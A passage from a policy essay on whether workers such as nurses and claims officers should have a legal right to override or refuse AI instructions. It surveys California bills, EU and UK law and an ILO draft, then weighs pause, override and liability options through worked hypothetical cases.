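The version of AB 2575 that reached Governor Newsom, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), would have barred employers from punishing workers who provide direct patient care solely for overriding a clinical AI system or relying on it. Workers would still have had to meet professional standards and follow their employer's written procedures. A hospital could have used this exception to defeat the rule by writing a procedure that forbade overrides, so the drafters excluded any policy that required staff to accept or defer to a system's output.

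Melissa Beebe, the cancer nurse who drew blood after a sepsis alert she was sure was wrong, worked in California. The bill might have protected her if she had refused to draw it. But her hospital could have argued that the blood test was sound practice after any alert, and that it was disciplining her for poor care rather than for the override. The phrase "based solely on" in the bill would have made that defence important.

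According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Newsom wrote that enforcing the ban would require the labor commissioner to decide clinical questions beyond that office's expertise. To avoid this, the bill stated that the commissioner need not decide whether a worker had met professional standards. But if a hospital claimed that it had punished a nurse for bad care, the commissioner would have had to judge whether that was the real reason, which is hard to do without some view of the care. The objection therefore has some force, though a medical board could have advised on the clinical question.

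A separate part of AB 2575 dealt with liability. Suppose clinical software recommends a dangerous dose, a nurse gives it and the patient sues the developer. California already bars the developer from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but the developer can still argue that it is not responsible because the nurse failed to override the software. AB 2575 would have barred that argument too. National Nurses United, a union that backed the bill, said it would stop companies from scapegoating health workers.

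The bill would have prevented a developer from escaping all liability by blaming the nurse. It would not have ended the moral crumple zone, because a defendant could still have presented evidence that the nurse was partly at fault, and the new rule would not have applied to malpractice claims against individual professionals. Newsom didn't discuss this part of the bill in his veto message, so the veto is weak evidence of whether he would accept it separately.

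Newsom also vetoed SB 903, which would have required a professional to interpret the results of mental-health questionnaires scored by AI. Unions still won seven of the nine AI bills they had campaigned for, as Johnson reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026). The president of the state's labour federation said there was more work to do on AI in healthcare.

An earlier Californian law, SB 1120, regulates insurers instead of hospitals. Since 2025, it has required that a licensed doctor or other qualified professional make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. Software may only assist. The law would not remove the pressure of a target like naviHealth's, because that target applied to the coordinators who refer patients, not to the doctors who decide.

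### A federal bill and a draft convention

The Right to Override Act, a federal bill, would let American health professionals override an AI system's output when their clinical judgement differed, and would bar employers from punishing them for it. This protection is similar to the one Newsom vetoed. The bill has not become law, and it would not cover claims officers or warehouse workers.

The International Labour Organization, a UN agency in which governments, employers and unions all vote, decided at its annual conference in June 2025 to draft a binding convention on platform work, with a non-binding recommendation. It scheduled the final discussion for June 2026. The 2025 draft would entitle platform workers to a written explanation of automated decisions that affect their work, and to human review of a suspension, a deactivation or a refusal to pay. The convention would bind only the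 countries that ratify it. Like the EU directive, the draft deals mainly with what a platform does to a worker.

### Who holds each right

The table separates the people who hold each right from those whom the law protects against retaliation, because they are not always the same.

| Law and status | Who holds the right | What triggers it | What it stops or requires | Who gets protection from retaliation |
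|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 (in force) | The person affected | A significant decision that software makes alone | Limits such decisions; usually requires human intervention on request | Nobody under this article |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from 2 December 2027 for listed uses) | No individual; the organisation must give some staff authority to override | Use of a high-risk system | Stops the use of systems that nobody can overrule or halt | People who report breaches of the Act |
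| EU Platform Work Directive, Article 10 (national laws due 2 December 2026) | Staff who oversee automated systems | An automated decision about a platform worker | Gives them authority to override it | The same staff |
| EU Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 to 12 (same deadline) | Drivers, couriers and other platform workers | A decision on an account, pay or working conditions; for Article 12, pressure or danger | Requires a human decision on account closures, and review on request; bans undue pressure on employees | Workers who complain |
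| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (in force) | The person affected | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Requires information, human intervention and a chance to contest | Nobody specifically |
| California SB 947 (from 1 July 2027) | An employee facing discipline or dismissal | The employer relies primarily on a system's output | Stops the employer from using an output that a human cannot corroborate | Employees who use the law or help to enforce it |
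| California AB 1979 (from 1 January 2027) | Licensed health professionals, indirectly | AI informs a patient's care | Requires reasonable steps to preserve their judgement | Nobody specifically |
| California AB 2575 (vetoed) | Workers providing direct patient care | They override or rely on clinical AI | Would have barred punishment, and the defence that they failed to override | The same workers |
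| US Right to Override Act (bill) | Health professionals | They disagree with clinical AI | Would let them override it | The same professionals |
| ILO convention on platform work (2025 draft) | Platform workers | An automated decision about their work or account | Would require an explanation and, for serious decisions, human review | Depends on the final text and national law |

Only the Platform Work Directive both gives officers authority to override an automated decision and expressly protects them for using it. It covers a small group, the staff who check a platform's decisions about other workers. AB 2575 would have protected a much larger group, including all bedside nurses in California. The proposals for health workers can also build on the professional duties that nurses already have to their patients, an advantage Brandt lacks.

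Most of these laws cover review or override, and hardly any cover refusal in the narrow sense of declining to act without deciding what should happen instead. The AI Act comes closest, because it requires that an overseer be able to decide not to use a system in a particular case. Workers who want to refuse usually have to rely on older rules about dangerous work or criminal orders.

Officers get some protection from laws that aren't about AI. California's warehouse quota law, AB 701, has applied since 2022. Staff at large warehouses need not meet a quota that would prevent them from taking breaks, using the toilet or complying with safety laws, and their employer may not punish them for missing it. If the employer penalises a worker within 90 days of a complaint about a quota, the law presumes retaliation until the employer proves otherwise. The law applies whether a manager or an algorithm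 set the quota. A similar rule for claims officers might let Brandt miss a closing target if she could meet it only by issuing denials she knew were wrong.

Without such a rule, her best option in Europe is to rely on the customer's rights. She can tell him that software made the decision and that he may ask for a human to intervene. The GDPR requires the insurer to disclose this anyway. If the insurer conceals it, Brandt could report the breach inside the company or to a regulator, and the EU's whistleblower directive, which covers data-protection law, would protect her from retaliation. The directive would not entitle her to hold back the letter in the meantime.

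## Policy arguments: should the law guarantee a right to refuse?

Hardly any current law lets officers refuse an AI's instruction without losing their jobs. Some unions want legislators to create a right to refuse. Other critics of AI management would rather change how employers choose and run the systems. Employers object that broad rules would burden harmless software.

### What the unions want

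American nurses make the clearest demand for a right to refuse. In April 2024 National Nurses United published a bill of rights that would let nurses override an AI's decision when clinically appropriate, "without the threat of discipline or discharge". They could do so only within their scope of practice, the work their licence covers.

The union argues that software misses much of what nurses see. In a survey it released in 2024, half the nurses said their employer used algorithms to help decide how ill patients were. OR Manager (2024) reports that 69% of these nurses said the computer's assessments did not match their own. The survey indicates how often nurses might want to override a system, but it doesn't show how often they would be right to.

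Bonnie Castillo, the union's executive director, told senators that hospitals were using AI to replace registered nurses with cheaper staff who follow algorithmic instructions. These staff would gain little from a right to refuse based on professional judgement, because they have no licence and less training.

Hospitals accept part of the nurses' argument. University of California Health, which runs the hospital where Melissa Beebe worked, has written that a clinician must review and validate every AI tool. But a hospital can require a nurse to review the output and still discipline her for rejecting it.

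The union also has jobs and pay to protect. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes strikers in New York with signs such as "Pay me like one of your AI robots". Those interests don't refute the clinical argument, but they are a reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake.

European unions prefer a broader principle, "human in command". The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU and includes employers as well as unions, promoted the phrase in 2017, when it called for people to keep control over machines at all times. In March 2026 the EESC adopted an opinion on how AI could strengthen workers' rights and improve their jobs. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* also accepts that humans must oversee algorithmic management.

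The principle leaves open which human is in command. At Hanna Brandt's insurer, that could be the director who bought the claims system, and Brandt would still have to issue the denial. Even a manager may have little real command. *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026), a news report in Finland's Demokraatti, warns that in the worst cases a worker's supervisor cannot explain the system's decisions. Susanna Salovaara, who runs the Finnish unions' lobbying office in Brussels, fears that politicians will weaken the EU's next rules.

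### Changing the system before anyone has to refuse

An officer who refuses an instruction acts alone and challenges only that instruction. The labour-law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano would instead let workers bargain collectively over a system's design and introduction. They argue that workers gain no real influence if their employer merely tells them about a system shortly before installing it.

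They want the EU's planned Quality Jobs Act to require employers to assess a system's risks before and during its use, suspend it if it does harm, and stay responsible for it even when an outside company supplied the software. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality without losing the gains in productivity. Three firms are too few to be conclusive, and Germany's strong tradition of works councils may have contributed to the result.

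Bargaining could do more for Brandt's customers than a right to refuse. If her union persuaded the insurer to use payment dates instead of posting dates, nobody would receive this kind of mistaken denial, whereas Brandt could refuse only the ones she notices. But negotiators can't foresee every fault, and a union may prefer to use its bargaining power on its members' pay.

Adams-Prassl, in *Regulating AI at Work*, a policy brief published at Oxford in June 2026, sets out eight options for legislators:

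1. Ban the monitoring of workers in some settings, such as bathrooms, and for some purposes, such as discouraging them from organising.
2. Allow algorithmic management only on a few legal grounds, and only if it is proportionate.
3. Make employers tell their staff about the systems they use.
4. Give the same information to workers' representatives.
5. Ban automated dismissal and require meaningful human involvement.
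6. Entitle workers to accurate decisions, with an explanation, a human review and correction of mistakes.
7. Make employers consult workers' representatives about buying, designing or changing a system.
8. Require yearly assessments of how the systems affect working conditions.

None of these is a right to refuse, though consultation might give staff room to depart from a system's instructions. Adams-Prassl describes how the telecommunications company BT Group involved repair workers in designing the software that would assign their jobs. The workers kept a say in their schedules and could respond to unforeseen events, and BT still made the savings it had hoped for.

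### Objections to broad rules

Governor Newsom's veto of SB 7, California's 2025 bill on automated management, is the best-known official argument against a broad mandate. In his veto message, reprinted in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), he objected, for example, to the bill's ban on employers using customer ratings as the main input to an automated decision, because he thought ratings could help them reward good staff. He shared the concern about automated discipline and dismissal, but first wanted to see how well forthcoming privacy regulations dealt with it.

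He signed the narrower SB 947 a year later, so he evidently objected more to the earlier bill's breadth than to requiring a human decision. Business groups also thought SB 7 was too broad. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, called it "sweeping" and asked for a targeted approach. State senator Steven Choi (2025), in *Veto Request*, objected that the bill covered low-risk software and decisions in which a human already took part.

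A right to refuse would also raise objections about cost, speed and consistency. Suppose Brandt's insurer decides 10,000 claims a week and its staff refuse instructions at the rates assumed in the earlier cost model. They would refuse 570 instructions, 80 of them wrong. If a reviewer spent half an hour on each refusal, at €30 per refusal, the insurer would need seven or eight full-time reviewers and would pay about €214 for each mistake caught. That is a low price for correcting a €4,000 burst-pipe claim but a high one for a €40 dispute. The other 490 customers would wait longer for decisions that were already correct.

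The objection about consistency is that two customers with identical claims might get different answers because different officers handled them. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes this as an old dilemma for public officials, who must treat everyone alike and also respond to individual circumstances. But a system can make the same mistake consistently, as Brandt's does with every customer whose payment the insurer posts late. If all refusals went to one review team, the insurer could correct such errors and still treat similar claims alike.

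### Green's argument against relying on people

Green goes further than the employers in doubting that human oversight works at all in its usual form. He collected 41 laws, bills and other policy documents on the oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human input.

He argues that all of them rely on abilities that people mostly lack. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having somebody approve each one. When people do have discretion, they often use it badly. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Agencies also tend to adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then expect the same staff to find its mistakes.

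Green also argues that oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable and shift the blame to junior staff. Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology blamed the operators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, show evidence that its staff can oversee it, and get public approval before using it. He thinks an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs frequent overrides.

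A right to refuse could have the same bad effect. Brandt's insurer might leave the error about posting dates uncorrected and tell a regulator that customers were safe because staff could refuse.

Some of Green's critics reply that oversight can work under the right conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four: enough power over the system and its effects, suitable access to information, self-control, and intentions that fit the overseer's role. A legal right to refuse gives overseers some of that power, but it doesn't give a nurse the patient's records or a claims officer time to read the file.

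Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have harmful incentives. He proposes building distrust of them into the institutions, for example by having several people decide together. While the EU was still debating its AI Act, The Parliament Magazine carried another proposal, to make testing of human oversight mandatory. An insurer could run such a test by planting known errors among real files and counting how many its staff caught.

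Green's evidence also mostly concerns people who decide the outcome themselves, which is harder than spotting a possible mistake and referring the case. His argument hardly affects the case for letting people refuse criminal orders, because that case does not depend on people predicting better than software. He gives good reasons not to make refusal the main safeguard against a bad system, but it could still be one of several.

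### One discharge under five laws

The effect of a right to refuse depends largely on how legislators word it. Some hospitals use software to plan discharges. National Nurse (2024), the magazine of National Nurses United, describes Qventus, a product that automates discharge planning to shorten patients' stays. Suppose a doctor at a hospital with discharge-planning software signs a conditional discharge each morning, and the software decides when the patient has met the conditions.

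At 2 pm the software instructs a nurse, Maureen Tully, to discharge Leonard Haskell by 4 pm. Haskell is 79, lives alone and is recovering from pneumonia. It has read his morning observations, which were good, but Tully has just found him confused and unable to stand.

| What the law provides | What Tully does | What happens to Haskell | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal on any ground | Declines, without having to say why | Stays until somebody else discharges him | The hospital, and any colleague who discharges him |
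| Refusal only for danger, illegality or professional judgement | Declines and states her clinical concern | Stays, unless the hospital may give the task to someone else | The hospital, or Tully if her concern was unreasonable |
| A pause until a person with authority answers | Presses "pause" and reports the confusion | Stays until a doctor confirms, changes or withdraws the instruction | The doctor who answers, and the hospital |
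| An override with reasons recorded | Changes the plan to "keep overnight" and writes why | Stays overnight | Tully, and the hospital as her employer |
| No refusal, with full liability on the deployer | Discharges him | Goes home | The hospital |

A right to refuse on any ground would be the easiest for Tully to use, but also for the hospital to defeat. The software can pass the task to an agency nurse who has never met Haskell. The hospital can also punish Tully without mentioning her refusal, for example by giving her fewer of the better-paid weekend shifts. The law could require the next nurse to read Tully's reason before doing the task, but this right doesn't require Tully to give one.

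Limiting refusal to danger, illegality or professional judgement would give the next nurse a reason to read and would partly answer the employers' complaint that the right is too broad. It would also give the hospital more to dispute. The hospital could classify discharge as bed management instead of clinical work, or assign it to an unlicensed assistant with no professional judgement to invoke. Brandt would usually have no right to refuse, since these grounds seldom cover a wrongly denied claim.

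The effect of a pause depends largely on what happens if nobody answers. If the discharge goes ahead after 30 minutes, a busy doctor can approve it by doing nothing, whereas the hospital has a strong reason to find a doctor if the discharge stays suspended. Legislators would have few examples to copy. Perez examined 40 instruments on AI governance and found that only seven contained binding requirements on stopping a system. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when the system could resume.

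The hospital could make the pause ineffective by overloading the doctor. If it discharged 200 patients a day and nurses paused instructions at the rates in the cost model, there would be about 11 pauses a day, which would take nearly two hours at ten minutes each. A doctor with two hours set aside could examine the patients, but one who had to answer between operations would probably just confirm the instructions. The hospital could also discourage pauses by counting them against nurses in their appraisals.

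Overriding the software is the fastest way to help Haskell, but it demands the most of Tully. She has to be right that he should stay, and she may have to answer for it if another patient comes to harm while waiting for his bed. A quota on overrides would discourage her, as would a menu of permitted reasons that left out sudden confusion. Green says researchers still need to evaluate measures such as written reasons and supervisor approval. A hospital that asks for written reasons for overrides could also ask for them in a random sample of cases where nurses agreed with the software, so that agreeing is not always less work.

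Full liability would prevent the hospital from blaming Tully in court, but it would discourage unsafe discharges only if injured patients claimed. Suppose that sending Haskell home saves the hospital €600 and carries a 10% chance of harm costing €50,000. The expected harm is €5,000, so a hospital that had to pay for all of it would keep him. If only one injured patient in ten claimed successfully, the hospital's expected bill would be €500, and it would save money by discharging him. Even under full liability, Tully might have to answer to her licensing board.

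Legislators could make the software's developer share the liability. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine how unevenly the EU's Act divides the job of preventing automation bias between the companies that provide a system and those that use it. A developer can put a warning on the screen, but only the hospital can reduce Tully's workload or abolish her discharge target. The hospital should therefore bear at least the liability that results from how it runs the ward.

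For most civilian work, a pause combined with liability on the deployer looks best. The pause deals with mistakes that staff notice, while liability gives the employer a reason to prevent the mistakes they miss and to leave the doctor enough time. The law would also have to stop employers from penalising staff for pausing in good faith. This conclusion rests on reasoning about incentives, and a trial in real hospitals could overturn it.

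### Emergencies

A pause is useful only when it is safe to wait. Haskell can probably stay in bed for another hour, but people in a burning building may die if a supervisor must first confirm the evacuation. Sometimes there isn't even time to override the machine. In the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, the car alerted its driver 0.2 seconds before the collision, according to The Parliament Magazine. Stopping a machine can also do harm. Perez notes that pressing an escalator's emergency button without cause can injure riders.

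A law could suspend the right to pause when delay would probably cause serious harm, and require a review afterwards. Employers would be tempted to call everything urgent. A hospital that runs short of beds every winter might treat every discharge as an emergency. To prevent this, the law could make employers list their emergency instructions in advance and justify each one.

A complete ban on refusing an AI's instructions in emergencies would go too far, because an AI system is most likely to fail in unusual conditions. An officer who can see that the evacuation route leads into a fire should be free to ignore the instruction to use it.

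### Armed forces

The case against a general right to refuse is stronger for soldiers than for anyone else. An army could not function if soldiers were free to decline any order, and an enemy could exploit every delay. Some missile defences have only seconds to respond.

Soldiers already have a duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, but that duty is of little use when software gives them only coordinates and a time. A narrower right would let them require a named superior to adopt an AI's instruction before they used lethal force to carry it out. They would still have to obey lawful orders, and a court would know whose order it was. Many people support "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons, but Green points out that there is no consensus on what the phrase means. Courts could more easily check whether a named commander had approved a particular strike.

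Commanders could get around this rule by approving hundreds of targets at once, so it would have to require them to decide on each target separately, with the evidence in front of them. Missile defence would need an exception. The right to refuse would be most valuable when a government used soldiers against its own population, because a few minutes' delay would seldom be a military disaster in that situation and an unlawful order could do lasting damage.

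### Prejudice and self-interest

Officers sometimes refuse for bad reasons. A nurse might delay the discharge of patients she likes, or turn away a new patient because her shift ends in ten minutes. Green cites research in which American judges often made harsher decisions about black defendants than about white ones with the same risk score. If officers could refuse without giving a reason, such behaviour would be hard to detect.

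The ban on discrimination should take priority over any right to refuse. Employers should be able to compare refusals across groups of patients or customers, because an officer can invent a reason for one refusal more easily than for a pattern of them. The comparison needs enough cases to distinguish a pattern from chance. If a nurse paused six of 50 discharges in one group and two of 50 in another, the difference could easily be chance. The same rates among 500 patients in each group would be strong evidence that she treated the groups differently, though the hospital would still have to check whether one group was more seriously ill.

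Forbidding refusal would not remove these motives. A prejudiced officer can still work slowly or alter what she enters into the system, and a tired nurse may find it easier to discharge Haskell than to argue. The instruction may also be discriminatory, in which case an officer who refuses it protects someone from prejudice.

The public also needs protection from officers who refuse to provide a lawful service on grounds of conscience, as Kim Davis did. The law could treat objections of conscience differently from reports of a mistake. If Brandt had a moral objection to handling a valid instruction, the insurer could pass the file to a willing colleague. If she reported that the customer had paid on time, nobody should issue the denial until someone had checked the bank statement.
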